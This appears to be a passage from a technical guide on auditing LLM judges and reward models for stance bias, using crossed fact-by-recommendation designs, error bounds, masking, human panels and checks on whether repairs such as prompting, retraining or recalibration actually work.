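The debate over human bias is about whether people reason rationally. An auditor can often ask the simpler question of whether the judge graded what the rubric told it to grade. A judge can draw sensible conclusions from all the information it has and still break an instruction to ignore the recommendation.

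If the rubric asks for correctness, the objection succeeds, and the only dispute is over the size of the gap. Suppose the rubric gives k points for a correct conclusion and the judge puts probability c on the side it favours. The expected points for the two memos are kc and k(1 − c), so the justified gap is

$$k(2c-1)$$

With k = 4 and c = 0.75, the judge's confidence supports a gap of two points. A gap of three would be too large at that confidence, and a gap of five would be too large even if the judge were certain.

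If the rubric covers structure or clarity, the objection is much weaker. A memo can state its recommendation first and define its terms whether or not congestion charges work. Results are harder to interpret when the rubric covers the quality of the evidence, because the Bayesian argument then applies directly. The auditor can weaken that argument by telling the judge to assume that every cited study has been checked and found reliable. The gap should then shrink, as it did when the judge was 98% sure of the study. If it doesn't, the judge may be rewarding agreement, or it may not be applying the assumption.

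Persuasiveness falls between correctness and clarity, since true claims may persuade people more easily. *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (Durmus and Cardie, 2019) found that readers' political and religious beliefs affected persuasion in online debates more than the debaters' use of language did. A judge that predicts whether an argument will persuade people therefore has to consider the audience's beliefs, not its own. A rubric that names the audience makes this easier to test. If the memo is for drivers who oppose the charge, a judge that supports the charge should still expect the memo against it to be more persuasive.

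The auditor can also have the judge score the same pairs in separate calls, once for correctness and once for clarity. A judge whose scores within a pair differ by 3 points on correctness and 0.2 on clarity is grading the two separately. If the gaps are 3 and 2.5, the judge's view of the conclusion is affecting its clarity scores, which should not depend on that view.

### Training a model to admire an invented man

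Zahraei and colleagues tried to rule out the objection by experiment. They invented a man called Dr. Soriel Anvik, then fine-tuned one copy of OLMo-3 7B, a small open model, on 1,002 documents that praised him and another on 836 that criticised him. They compared the models' persuasiveness ratings, on the usual scale from 1 to 7, with those from before training.

| Training documents | What the model rated | Average change | Largest example |
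|---|---|---|---|
| Praising | Positive statements | +1.18 to +1.20 | +5 |
| Praising | Stronger negative arguments | −1.04 to −1.10 | −6 |
| Critical | Negative statements | +1.32 | +6 |
| Critical | Positive statements | −1.73 | −6 |

The averages are a much better guide to the effect than the examples. After training on praise, the score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6. After training on criticism, the score for "Soriel Anvik is compassionate" fell from 7 to 1. Those starting scores are odd for bare statements about a man the model knew nothing about. If scores varied that much before training, some would have changed a lot whatever the documents contained, and picking the largest changes exaggerates the effect. However, each average comes from only one or two of the four prompts.

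Even so, the experiment is good evidence that training on one-sided documents can change how a model grades arguments. Within each copy, ratings rose for one side and fell for the other, so a general shift toward higher or lower scores after training can't explain the result. Facts about Anvik can't explain it either, because no such facts exist.

However, Zahraei and colleagues go too far in claiming that using a fictional man entirely eliminates the problem of truth-tracking. The model was given a thousand documents saying that he was admirable. A person who had read only those documents about him would reasonably believe them and distrust an argument that he was evil. The experiment separates the model's belief from the truth, but not from the evidence the model was given.

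Other work suggests that models can come to believe documents of this kind. *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, a LessWrong post, describes fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents that said some AI models would count as moral persons in 2027. The model scored highly on measures of how deeply it held the belief.

The rubric is a better answer to the objection here. "Soriel Anvik is honest" contains no argument, so it should score badly on quality of argument even if the model has excellent reasons to believe it. This answer doesn't work for the stronger negative arguments, because a model that believed the praise could reasonably doubt the evidence in them.

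The two copies differ in how they were trained as well as in their documents. Zahraei and colleagues trained the first with QLoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights, for 40 passes through its documents. They trained all the weights of the second for 500 passes, although the effect was already stable after 100. We therefore can't tell whether criticism has a stronger effect than praise or the training was just more intensive.

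A better test would vary how trustworthy the documents are. An auditor could train one copy of the model on praise from independent biographers and another on the same praise labelled as advertising that Anvik had paid for. A model that uses evidence sensibly should change its ratings less in the second case. According to the LessWrong post, putting the new belief in the prompt also worked, so a version of this test might not need fine-tuning.

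### Reading a gap

The table shows how to interpret a gap in favour of the judge's prior once the auditor has checked that the answers match in other respects and ruled out noise. Rubrics for persuasiveness or quality of evidence fall between the two kinds, so a gap under them is weaker evidence of bias than a gap under a rubric for clarity.

| Question | Does the rubric include correctness? | What a gap means | What to check |
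|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Yes | The judge should have a gap if its belief is true, and having none would be a fault. | Whether the belief is true, and whether the gap is larger than the points for correctness allow |
| Factual | No | The judge's knowledge may explain the gap but doesn't justify it. The judge isn't following the rubric. | Whether the rubric clearly says to ignore the truth of the conclusion |
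| Contested | Yes | The gap could reflect bias or a sound reading of the evidence, and the scores alone can't show which. | What experts on both sides say about the evidence, and whether the judge's stated confidence supports a gap this large |
| Contested | No | This is the strongest evidence of bias, because the judge has the least excuse for using its own view. | Whether the gap also appears on minimal pairs and on memos by other writers |

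## Auditing advice whose quality depends on its position

A memo about whether a company should expand is useful mainly for its recommendation. Good organisation and clear writing don't turn a wrong recommendation into good advice, so a rubric for strategy memos has to give points for the right choice. When the facts of a case favour one option, as they usually do, two opposing memos deserve different grades. The gap between their scores then combines the judge's bias with a fair reward for the better advice.

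Waiting for the outcome doesn't solve the problem. If the company expands and loses money, nobody finds out what it would have earned by holding back. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) models this with a government that makes decisions and an opposition that proposes alternatives, where the public sees only the results of the government's choices. If both sides simply recommend what they think best, the record can't show whether the country would have done better by following the opposition.

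The results are more hopeful if both sides are trying to look better informed. A suitable scoring rule can identify which one knows more when they choose at the same time, but no such rule works in general when one responds to the other. An exception is an organisation that receives one risky project at a time and can accept or reject it, where a rule exists if the adviser speaks first but not if the decision-maker does. These results concern long records of decisions, though, and an auditor usually has to assess a single memo using only the facts available when it was written.

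If a memo reports strong sales, reversing its recommendation makes it inconsistent with those facts, and a fair judge should give the reversed memo a lower score. If the auditor also changes the sales figures, the two memos no longer describe the same company.

### Crossing the facts with the recommendation

The auditor can use a crossed design, which varies the facts and the recommendation separately. The following example is hypothetical.

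A bakery chain with 60 shops is deciding whether to open 20 more in a neighbouring region. Its case file has two versions, which differ only in the profit forecast based on a trial shop. In one version, the new shops would add £2 million a year to profit, and in the other they would reduce it by £2 million a year.

The auditor writes two memos. The first recommends opening the shops and gives a plan, a budget, the main risk and a date for reviewing progress. The second recommends staying at 60 shops and gives the same four details for improving the existing shops. Neither memo quotes the forecast, so the auditor can pair either memo with either file unchanged. The judge's measured prior favours expansion. In each call, the judge reads one file and one memo and scores the quality of the advice out of 10.

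| | Memo recommends expanding | Memo recommends holding back | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts favour expanding | 8.0 | 5.5 | +2.5 |
| Facts favour holding back | 6.5 | 7.0 | −0.5 |

An auditor who used only the first file would report a bias of 2.5 points towards expansion, while one who used only the second would report a bias of half a point against it. Both figures would include the points the judge gave for good advice.

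With all four scores, the auditor can separate the two. The memo for expansion averages 7.25 and the memo against it 6.25, so the stance effect is 1.0. The two combinations in which the memo fits the facts average 7.5 and the other two average 6.0, so the reward for fitting the facts is 1.5. If d₁ is the gap in the first row and d₂ the gap in the second,

$$\text{stance effect}=\frac{d_1+d_2}{2},\qquad \text{reward for fit}=\frac{d_1-d_2}{2}$$

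The auditor should report both numbers, because a judge that ignores the case file can easily have a stance effect of zero. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found a similar problem when seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Human annotators separated edits that changed only a claim's style from edits that made it overreach. The judges correctly kept their verdict on 94.5% of the style edits, but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that made a claim overreach. They were better at noticing when a claim had been broadened to cover more situations than when it had been stated more firmly. Business cases may be easier for judges than scientific claims, but an auditor should still check that the reward for fit is clearly above zero before interpreting the stance effect.

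Each memo fits one file and not the other, so a judge can't earn the reward for fit by preferring a certain length or tone. Many existing test sets lack this protection. Using only the surface form of the answers, Chen and colleagues correctly predicted 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets.

Both versions of the file also have to be believable. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) had seven models analyse invented attacks by one country on another, then swapped which country was the aggressor. One model, Qwen3.5-122B, rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of the pairs that involved real tension or conflict. Instructing it to accept the stated facts made its answers more even. A judge that knows a real chain failed in a region might likewise distrust the favourable forecast, so it's safer to invent the company, set the case in the future and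 tell the judge to treat the file as accurate.

An audit needs more than one company. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) measured how judges' scores changed when the same text carried different author labels, and how much of each judge's bias persisted from one document to another. The persistent share was 62% for one judge and 19% for another, but these estimates came from four texts and the paper calls them unreliable. If stance effects vary as much between cases, an auditor needs dozens of decisions, including some where the judge's prior favours caution. The two gaps for each decision count as one observation of the stance effect.

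### When one set of facts is stronger

The calculation is exact only if the two files favour their own sides equally. Let m₁ be the number of points by which the memo for expansion deserves to win under the first file, and m₂ the number by which the memo for holding back deserves to win under the second. If the judge's bias adds δ points to the memo for expansion in both cases, then

$$d_1=\delta+m_1,\qquad d_2=\delta-m_2$$

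$$\frac{d_1+d_2}{2}=\delta+\frac{m_1-m_2}{2}$$

The estimate is therefore the true effect plus half the difference in strength between the two sets of facts. If m₁ and m₂ are both 1.5, the true effect is 1.0. But if m₁ is 2.5 and m₂ is 0.5, an unbiased judge would give the same four scores.

Using £2 million in both forecasts doesn't guarantee that m₁ and m₂ are equal, and repeating the judge's calls doesn't reduce the error from any difference between them. Adding more decisions helps only if the stronger facts sometimes support one side and sometimes the other. An auditor who finds it easier to write convincing cases for growth will make the same error every time. The memos also have to match in other respects. If the memo for expansion is better written, that advantage appears in both rows and becomes part of the estimate.

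#### Bounding the error

The scores limit how large the error can be. Subtracting the second gap from the first gives m₁ + m₂ = 3.0. If each file favours its intended side at least slightly, neither m₁ nor m₂ is negative, so the error term lies between −1.5 and 1.5. The true effect is then between −0.5 and 2.5. The single-case audits would have reported these two values as their results, but each is only a limit on the bias.

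The auditor can check that each file favours its intended side by asking people to read it without the memos and choose an option. Chen and colleagues required at least 75% agreement among their annotators on whether an edit changed the correct verdict, and the auditor could use the same threshold.

To get a narrower range, the auditor has to limit how unequal the two files could be. If neither favours its side more than R times as strongly as the other, the error is at most

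$$\text{reward for fit}\times\frac{R-1}{R+1}$$

If R = 2, the error is at most 0.5 points, so the true effect is between 0.5 and 1.5 points. R would have to be at least 5 for the error to explain the whole one-point effect. The auditor can ask people to rate how strongly each file favours its side, on a scale from 0 to 10. If the average ratings are 6 and 5, it's hard to believe that one file is five times as strong as the other. The ratings are only a rough guide, because a point on this scale may not correspond to a fixed number of points under the rubric.

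Sometimes the auditor can work out which file is stronger. For example, if the new shops need ten-year leases but a chain that holds back can still expand next year, expanding wrongly is a worse mistake than holding back wrongly. In that case, m₂ is larger than m₁ and the true effect is more than 1.0.

Weaker facts also narrow the range, because its width is m₁ + m₂. Suppose the auditor repeats the test with forecasts of plus and minus £0.5 million, and the gaps are 1.4 and 0.6. The true effect must lie between those two numbers, whether or not the facts are equally strong. But it's harder to be sure that a small forecast loss favours holding back, and a judge's response to such small forecasts is a poor test of whether it reads the file.

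Using forecasts of several sizes gives the advantages of both. In this example, the gap is 1.0 points when the forecast is zero and rises by about 0.75 points for each extra £1 million. The judge would score the two memos equally only if expansion were forecast to lose about £1.3 million a year. A manager may find that figure easier to understand than a gap in points. However, using it assumes that the two options are evenly balanced when the forecast is zero, which may be wrong if expansion carries more risk.

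### Comparing judges with opposite priors

Other methods rely on different assumptions, so they are useful checks on the crossed design. One is to give the same file and the same two memos to a second judge whose prior favours holding back. Whatever the memo for expansion deserves for its writing and its fit with the facts, it deserves from both judges. Call that deserved advantage q, and let b₁ and b₂ be the two judges' leans towards expansion. The difference between their gaps is

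$$(q+b_1)-(q+b_2)=b_1-b_2$$

Since q cancels, the memos don't have to match and the facts don't have to be balanced. But the auditor learns only the relative bias. Suppose the judges' gaps are 2.5 and 0.7, a difference of 1.8. The first judge might lean 1.0 towards expansion and the second 0.8 against it. Or the first might lean 1.8 towards expansion and the second not lean at all, or both might lean towards it, by 2.8 and 1.0.

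Judges could realistically share a lean, because models take the same side on many issues. *PoliticsBench* chose its three judges for their positions in its own early tests, where Grok 4.1 was the rightmost model, GPT-4.1-mini the leftmost and Claude 3.7 Sonnet relatively centrist. The judges rated the political direction of three control answers, with positive numbers for the left. The left-wing answer averaged 50.1, the right-wing answer −62.3 and the supposedly balanced answer 15.5. The standard deviation for the balanced answer was only 1.59, so comparing the judges with one another would have revealed almost nothing about a shared lean. The judges may all have leaned the same way, or the answer itself may have been slightly left-wing.

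The cancellation also requires both judges to use the scale in the same way. If one judge spreads its scores out more, q has a larger effect on its gap, and subtracting the gaps leaves part of q behind. The auditor can test for this with the control pairs that differ only in quality. If one judge gives those pairs an average gap of 2 points and the other 3, the auditor can rescale the second judge's scores before comparing them. The auditor could instead train two copies of one model on opposite views, as Zahraei and colleagues did with their invented man, since the copies are more likely to share a scale.

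Researchers sometimes use a single judge and assume that its bias cancels when they subtract one condition from another. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) makes this assumption explicit and uses three judges to guard against the bias of any one. The judges' ratings of the models' baseline political leanings had correlations of at least 0.91, while their measurements of how far those leanings moved after users stated an identity and an opinion had correlations between 0.38 and 0.76. Some of that drop is normal, because subtraction removes the large differences between answers and keeps the noise. But a stance-swap audit also relies on a difference between scores, so high agreement on ordinary scores is weak evidence that two judges will agree on that difference.

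Adding more judges doesn't remove a lean they share, which is also why repeated votes barely helped in the study by Yang and colleagues.

### Scoring the parts of a memo separately

The auditor can also ask the judge to score each part of the memo in a separate call. Suppose the judge gives both bakery memos the same marks for clarity, budget and treatment of risk, but gives them 9 and 4 for fit with the forecast. If the rubric gives each part a quarter of the points, the overall scores should differ by 1.25. They actually differed by 2.5, so the marks for the parts explain only half of the gap.

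This comparison shows bias only if the marks for the parts are fair and the rubric's weights are right. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about both conditions. It divides a verdict into perception (how the judge compares two answers on particular attributes) and prioritization (how much each attribute counts towards the overall choice). Its 21 judges compared 50,013 pairs of answers, first overall and then on 87 attributes such as clarity, humour and factual accuracy. They judged each attribute in separate calls, with the two answers presented in both orders.

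Judges often agreed about the attributes even when they disagreed about the winner. Cao and colleagues left out two small models that picked the second answer about 80% of the time. Among the other 19 judges, pairs that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one example, 8 judges preferred one home-workout plan and 11 preferred the other. All 19 found one plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found the other more insightful. The judges seem to have disagreed mainly about how much those qualities mattered.

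The results are less encouraging for strategy advice. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on harmfulness 91.5% of the time, but on the quality of an answer's strategy only 68.4% of the time and on factual accuracy 64.2%. Random choices would agree half the time. The spread in the weights judges gave to strategy quality was also almost six times what estimation error alone would produce, the highest ratio for any attribute. An auditor should therefore expect judges to disagree about both how good a strategy is and how much that should count.

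The 85.9% figure also includes only comparisons in which each judge gave the same answer in both orders. When Cao and colleagues used only the first reading, judges agreed on 76.5% of attribute comparisons and 76.7% of overall choices, so asking about attributes no longer had an advantage. An auditor who scores each part of a memo only once may therefore get scores no more reliable than the overall score. Narrow questions, such as whether the budget adds up or whether the memo names the main risk, should give the judge's stance less influence than a general question about strategy.

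Cao and colleagues estimated one set of weights for each judge and didn't swap stances. A biased judge might use different weights depending on whether a memo matches its prior. The auditor can test this by estimating the weights separately for memos that match the prior and memos that contradict it. If the treatment of risk accounts for 10% of the score in the first group and 40% in the second, the judge is applying a different standard to the second group, even if its marks for risk are accurate.

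### Masking the names that reveal the side

A judge can't favour a side that it doesn't recognise, so the auditor can try masking the options. If the bakery were choosing between two regions, the auditor could call them Region X and Region Y and put everything relevant about them in the case file. Masking works less well for a choice between expanding and holding back, because the judge can tell that a plan to open 20 shops supports expanding. The auditor could reduce both plans to lists of costs, returns and risks, but the judge would then be grading something quite different from the memos it will see in use.

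Abboud and colleagues used masking to check their judges. Their main judge, Claude Opus 4.5, compared a model's two analyses of each invented attack and scored from 0 to 15 how unevenly the model had treated the countries. For 1,050 of these pairs, the researchers replaced the countries' names with "Country X" and "Country Y", and also replaced nationalities, capitals, leaders and recognisable places.

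Masking lowered the average score by 0.25 points for countries in tension or conflict and by 0.05 points for fictional countries. A fictional country has no real identity to hide, so the 0.05 measures the effect of the placeholder wording. The remaining 0.20 is the estimated effect of knowing which countries were involved. Judging unmasked pairs a second time didn't change their average score.

The researchers also asked the judges to guess the hidden countries. The second judge, GLM-4.7, identified both countries in about 10% of the masked pairs that involved active conflicts, and in 45% when the researchers replaced only the country names. An auditor who masks a memo should run a similar test, because the remaining details may reveal the side. Swapping the placeholder labels also helps. GLM-4.7 preferred one of the two, so Abboud and colleagues didn't use its judgments of which country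 a model had favoured.

The average change was small, but the changes for some countries were larger. Among pairs in which Claude judged that the model had favoured one side, the share favouring Israel fell from 78% to 50% when the names were hidden, and the share favouring the United States fell from 79% to 54%. The share favouring Ukraine fell less, from 82% to 72%. Abboud and colleagues point out that such changes could reflect either the judge's prior views or legitimate knowledge that the masking removed, and their design can't separate the two.

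An auditor can combine masking with the crossed design. Suppose the stance effect is 1.0 with the names visible and 0.3 with them hidden. The file contains the same figures both times, so any imbalance between the two sets of facts affects both estimates equally and cancels when the auditor subtracts one from the other. The remaining 0.7 points come from recognising the side. This difference measures bias only if the names carry no information relevant to the quality of the advice. If the judge associates a region's name with strict planning laws that the file doesn't mention, part of the 0.7 comes from that knowledge. If the judge can still guess the side from other details when the names are hidden, the true effect of recognising it is probably larger than 0.7.

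### Asking people on both sides

The auditor can also compare the judge's scores with the opinions of people on different sides of the issue. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of standard on political questions. The researchers chose 20 issues on which Americans are divided, took 200 questions from Reddit posts and generated 1,600 responses. Each of 7,434 participants gave their own position on four issues and rated one response on each. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

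Their standard for neutrality is *maximum equal approval*. They first discard any response if an alternative has higher approval from one side and at least equal approval from the other. Of the rest, they choose the one with the smallest difference in approval between the sides. The table shows the average approval of four kinds of response, all from GPT-5.4. The balanced response contained a short paragraph for each side.

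| Response | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The balanced response came closest to the standard on 60% of the issues, but the two one-sided responses are more useful for a stance-swap audit. People approved much more of the response that argued their own side, by almost the same margin in both groups. If the two groups count equally, both one-sided responses average 0.61 approval. A judge that scored one of them clearly higher over the whole set would be disagreeing with an evenly divided panel.

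A panel like this can also help estimate the error term in the crossed design. Suppose equal numbers of people who favour growth and people who favour caution score all four combinations of file and memo. They prefer the memo for expansion by 2.0 points under the first file and the memo for holding back by 1.4 under the second. Their average gap is 0.3 in favour of expansion, and their reward for fit is 1.7. If the two groups are equally biased toward their own sides, the 0.3 comes from stronger facts or better writing on the expansion side. The judge's reward for fit was only 1.5, so the correction for the judge is 0.3 × 1.5/1.7, or about 0.26, which lowers its stance effect from 1.0 to about 0.74.

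The assumption that both groups are equally partial can fail. On abortion, conservatives gave the balanced response 26% less approval than the response that argued their side, while the average loss across all issues was under 10%. Stray and colleagues attribute such large drops to disapproval of including the other side at all. If one group reacts more strongly than the other, its partiality will look like a difference in quality.

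People can also approve of advice that is wrong. A panel of managers, for example, could approve equally of two expansion plans that would both lose money. A panel's ratings are therefore most useful where the right choice depends on priorities that people legitimately disagree about. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions about values, such as whether to support a carbon tax. They did not test business advice, and they recruited only in the United States.

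### Reporting a range

An auditor who accepts none of these assumptions can still draw some conclusions from the four bakery scores. The judge scored the memo for expansion one point higher on average. If the judge is a reward model, that difference will push an adviser towards expansion when training uses the two files equally often. The gap between the two memos' scores also moved by three points when only the forecast changed, so the judge was using the case file. But without further assumptions, the auditor can't say how much of the one-point average gap is bias, or whether there is any bias at all.

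A different set of scores could support a stronger conclusion. Suppose the judge had scored the memo for expansion 7.5 under the unfavourable forecast and the memo for holding back 7.0. If the second file does favour holding back and the memos are equally well written, the judge preferred the advice that didn't fit the facts, and it must have a bias of at least half a point towards expansion in that case. This conclusion doesn't require the two files to be equally strong or the bias to be the same under both. Similarly, if two judges consistently rank the same pair in opposite orders under the same rubric, at least one of them is wrong, even if they use their scales differently.

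The auditor should report the size of the bias as a range and state the assumption that produces that range. These are the ranges for the bakery example.

| Assumption about the two files | Stance effect |
|---|---|
| Each favours its intended side | −0.5 to 2.5 |
| Neither is more than three times as strong as the other | 0.25 to 1.75 |
| Neither is more than twice as strong as the other | 0.5 to 1.5 |
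| They are equally strong | 1.0 |

Readers can then choose the assumption they find believable. All four rows depend on the assumptions that the memos match in writing quality and that the judge's bias adds the same number of points under both files. Estimates from masking, a panel or a second judge should appear separately, because averaging them would hide which assumptions each one depends on. If one of these estimates falls outside the range, at least one assumption is probably wrong.

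The table leaves out sampling error. With many decisions, the auditor can calculate both ends of the range for each decision, average each end across decisions, and widen the resulting range by 1.96 standard errors at each end. If 60 decisions give an average range of 0.5 to 1.5, with a standard error of 0.15 at each end, the reported range would be about 0.2 to 1.8. This is good evidence of a lean towards expansion, but if the smallest effect of interest is 0.3, it doesn't quite show that the lean is large enough to matter.

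Showing that a judge is even-handed is harder, because the whole range has to lie within the margin. With a margin of 0.3 and a reward for fit of 1.5, this is possible only if neither file is more than 1.5 times as strong as the other, even when the average gap is zero and there is no sampling error. The requirement is easier to meet when the facts are weaker. If the reward for fit is only 0.3, the range stays within the margin however unequal the files are, as long as each favours its intended side.

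## Checking whether a fix has worked

A developer whose judge has a stance effect can rewrite its instructions, retrain it, correct its verdicts afterwards or add more judges. The auditor then runs the old and new versions on the same pairs and compares the results.

### Instructions and requests for reasons

Changing the judge's instructions is the easiest repair, and it appears to be the only one here whose effect on a stance gap has been measured. Zahraei and colleagues ran their claim test under four prompts, including one that told the judge to rate the rhetoric whether or not it agreed. The gap on harmful claims and misinformation persisted under all four. For the final version of Tulu-3, the misinformation gap was 3.14 points under the first prompt and between 2.97 and 3.42 under the others, so the best prompt removed only about 5% of it.

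The gap grew in 35% to 43% of conditions when the judge was explicitly told to be independent, and in 40% when it was asked for reasons. If an instruction had no effect, the gap would still grow by chance in about half of the conditions. These percentages are therefore evidence that the instructions don't reliably help, but not that they usually do harm.

OLMo-3-7B's jump from 0.36 to 2.86 in the debate test is harder to dismiss as chance. Its written reasons were about factual accuracy instead of the structure of the speeches, so asking for reasons may have led the model to consider whether each side's claims were true.

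*Judging Against the Reference* found a similar limit. The researchers replaced the correct reference answer with a wrong one and told judges to grade against it. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Step-by-step reasoning, worked examples and detailed instructions did not solve the problem. Changing the model helped much more. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B fell to 85.2%, and the ordinary version to 49.3%.

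Recent judges also respond well to warnings about other biases. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three judges on seven biases, none of them stance. In the authority test, wrong answers had invented citations and correct answers had none. Warning Claude Opus 4.6 about such citations raised its accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6%, while having it criticise its own verdict raised accuracy only to 84.4%. When its verdict was still wrong after self-criticism, it had typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still called the verdict unbiased.

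A warning may work less well on stance than on authority. The judge's knowledge helps it in the authority test once it ignores the citation, but in a stance pair its knowledge or opinion may cause the gap. The authority test also can't detect overcorrection, because a judge that marked down every citation would do well on it. A judge warned about stance might similarly start marking down memos it agrees with, which would make the stance effect negative.

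### Training on altered answers

Developers can also train a judge on pairs of answers built to expose a bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* introduced JudgeBiasBench, which measures how often a judge that was right about a pair gets it wrong after the researchers add a biasing feature. For example, they might make the worse answer sound more confident and the better one less so. To reduce these errors, they kept the better answer in each training pair and had GPT-4o write worse answers that emphasised the feature.

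Training that included biased answers reduced the error rate of a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without those answers reduced it only to 20.7%. For reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 33.3% after ordinary training and 12.2% with the new method. The benchmark doesn't cover stance, and its "sycophancy" test measures whether the judge prefers answers that agree with the user.

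After training, the judge was right on 77.4% of the altered pairs and 72.1% of the originals, and the reward model was right on 80.5% and 75.5%. A model that ignored the added features should do about equally well on both sets. Both models may have learned to treat the features as signs of a bad answer, although the alterations could also have made the worse answers easier to spot.

Stance training could go wrong in the same way. Suppose every training pair contains a strong memo opposing the congestion charge and a weak memo supporting it. A judge that favours the charge could learn to mark down any memo supporting it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) also adds the unwanted feature only to the rejected answer. In stance training, the developer should make the weaker memo agree with the judge's prior in half of the pairs and disagree in the other half.

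Training a judge to give matched memos equal scores has a different risk, which is that the judge could learn to give everything the same score. Including pairs that differ in quality would help prevent this. For each question, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, had one model write a second answer that reversed the correct verdict on a single criterion. Another model checked each pair in both orders. Training on these pairs as well as single answers raised the average F1 score, which reflects both false positives and false negatives, from 87.9 to 90.4. The six criteria included hallucination and criminality but not stance.

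*FairJudge* (2026) also trains judges on preferred and rejected verdicts, but it targets "non-semantic" biases, which would exclude stance. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses pairs of left and right prompts, but it trains the model that writes the answers. Part of the reward depends on a judge's rating of political balance, so a political bias in that judge could pass to the trained model.

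### Recalibrating the verdicts

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) presents CallM, a method that corrects a judge's stated confidence without changing the judge itself. It compares that confidence with human preferences to find groups of answer pairs on which the judge is consistently overconfident or underconfident. Suppose that, across one group of pairs, the judge gives an average probability of 70% that the memo for the charge is better, but people prefer that memo only half the time. CallM would lower the judge's probability for those pairs towards 50%.

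On five datasets, the method reduced calibration errors by a median of 64% for those related to position, 60% for length and 46% for the family of the model that wrote the answer. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. The researchers did not test stance.

Human preferences are a poor target if the people who gave them have a stance effect too. If 70% of those people prefer the memo for the charge because they support the policy, CallM will treat the judge's 70% as correct. The developer would need labels from equal numbers of supporters and opponents, as with the people who checked the memos.

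Labels showing which memo agrees with the judge's prior would also help CallM. When the researchers supplied the length groups instead of leaving the method to find them, the remaining length error fell by another 32% on average. CallM currently works only for pairwise choices. It also corrects averages over groups without testing whether reversing a memo's stance changes the verdict, so a stance-swap audit is still necessary afterwards.

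### Panels of judges

A panel keeps any lean its members share. If three judges favour the charge by 1.4, 1.0 and 0.6 points, the panel favours it by 1.0.

Even random errors may not cancel. If the errors of K votes have a correlation of ρ, the votes reduce variance by as much as this number of independent votes:

$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

Yang and colleagues tested judges on LLMBar, a set of tricky answer pairs. Votes from Qwen3 judges had correlations of 0.944 to 0.972, which makes five votes equivalent to 1.02 to 1.05 independent votes. For MiniMax judges, the correlations were 0.664 to 0.706, which makes five votes equivalent to about 1.3 or 1.4.

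These figures are for repeated votes from one model, but panels of different models also did worse than they would have if the models' errors had been independent. Yang and colleagues measured general errors, not stance effects. A mixed panel would have little chance of cancelling a lean on the issues where every model in Triedman and Shmatikov's study took the same side.

A panel is more promising if the auditor has measured that its judges lean in opposite directions. If one judge leans 1.0 points for the charge and another leans 0.8 points against it, their average lean is 0.1 points for the charge. The balance has to hold on each topic, though, because the same two judges might lean the same way on rent control.

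Another option is to have models debate before the judge decides. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) found that people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change judged factual claims more accurately after a debate than after advice from a single AI. This is evidence that debate can help people whose prior beliefs differ, but judging factual claims accurately is different from grading opposing memos evenly.

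### Fairer scores or flatter ones

The easiest way to shrink a stance effect is to shrink every difference between scores, so the auditor has to score the control pairs, which differ only in quality, again. In this hypothetical example, those pairs measure the quality gap, which is the average score difference between a sound memo and a flawed one with the same stance.

| Judge | Stance effect | Quality gap | Stance effect divided by quality gap |
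|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| After repair A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| After repair B | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.05 |

Repair A only compresses the scores, which makes the bias look three quarters smaller. If it shrinks every difference by the same factor, the judge will rank memos exactly as before, and the full bias will return if the developer then rescales the scores for use as rewards. Repair B removes nearly all of the bias and keeps almost all of the judge's sensitivity to quality.

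The auditor should set two requirements before seeing the results. In this example, the stance effect must be within 0.5 points of zero, and the quality gap must not fall by more than 0.4. Suppose repair B's stance effect is measured on 150 topics, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The 90% interval runs from −0.06 to 0.26, so the repair meets the first requirement.

For the second requirement, suppose the auditor uses both judges to score 60 control pairs, each on a different topic. The quality gap falls by 0.1 on average, and the standard deviation of the change is 0.8. The upper end of the 90% interval for the fall is 0.27, which is below 0.4. Repair A could meet the first requirement, but it fails the second because its quality gap fell by 1.5.

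The auditor should report the quality gap separately for each stance. If the original judge deducts one point for a flaw on its own side and three for the same flaw on the other, a successful fix could change both deductions to two points and leave the average the same.

A repair can also work in only one scoring format. *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (2026) tested whether a judge marked down hedged answers. After the researchers repaired their multilingual prompt templates, the penalty largely disappeared from pointwise scores. In pairwise choices between equally correct answers, the judge still preferred the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases.

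### New topics and new wordings

A judge trained on audit pairs may learn to recognise them, for example by giving an 8 to any four-part memo about congestion charges. The auditor should set some topics aside before the repair begins and keep them from the developer. If the stance effect falls from 1.2 to 0.1 on the training topics but only to 0.9 on the new ones, the judge has mostly learned the training topics.

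The final test should also use different wording from the training data. If the developer trained on mirrored memos, the test should include minimal pairs, memos by other writers and rewritten answers from the actual product. A developer who tries ten prompts on the same pairs and keeps the one with the smallest gap will get some of the improvement by luck, so only the chosen prompt should be tested on the new topics.

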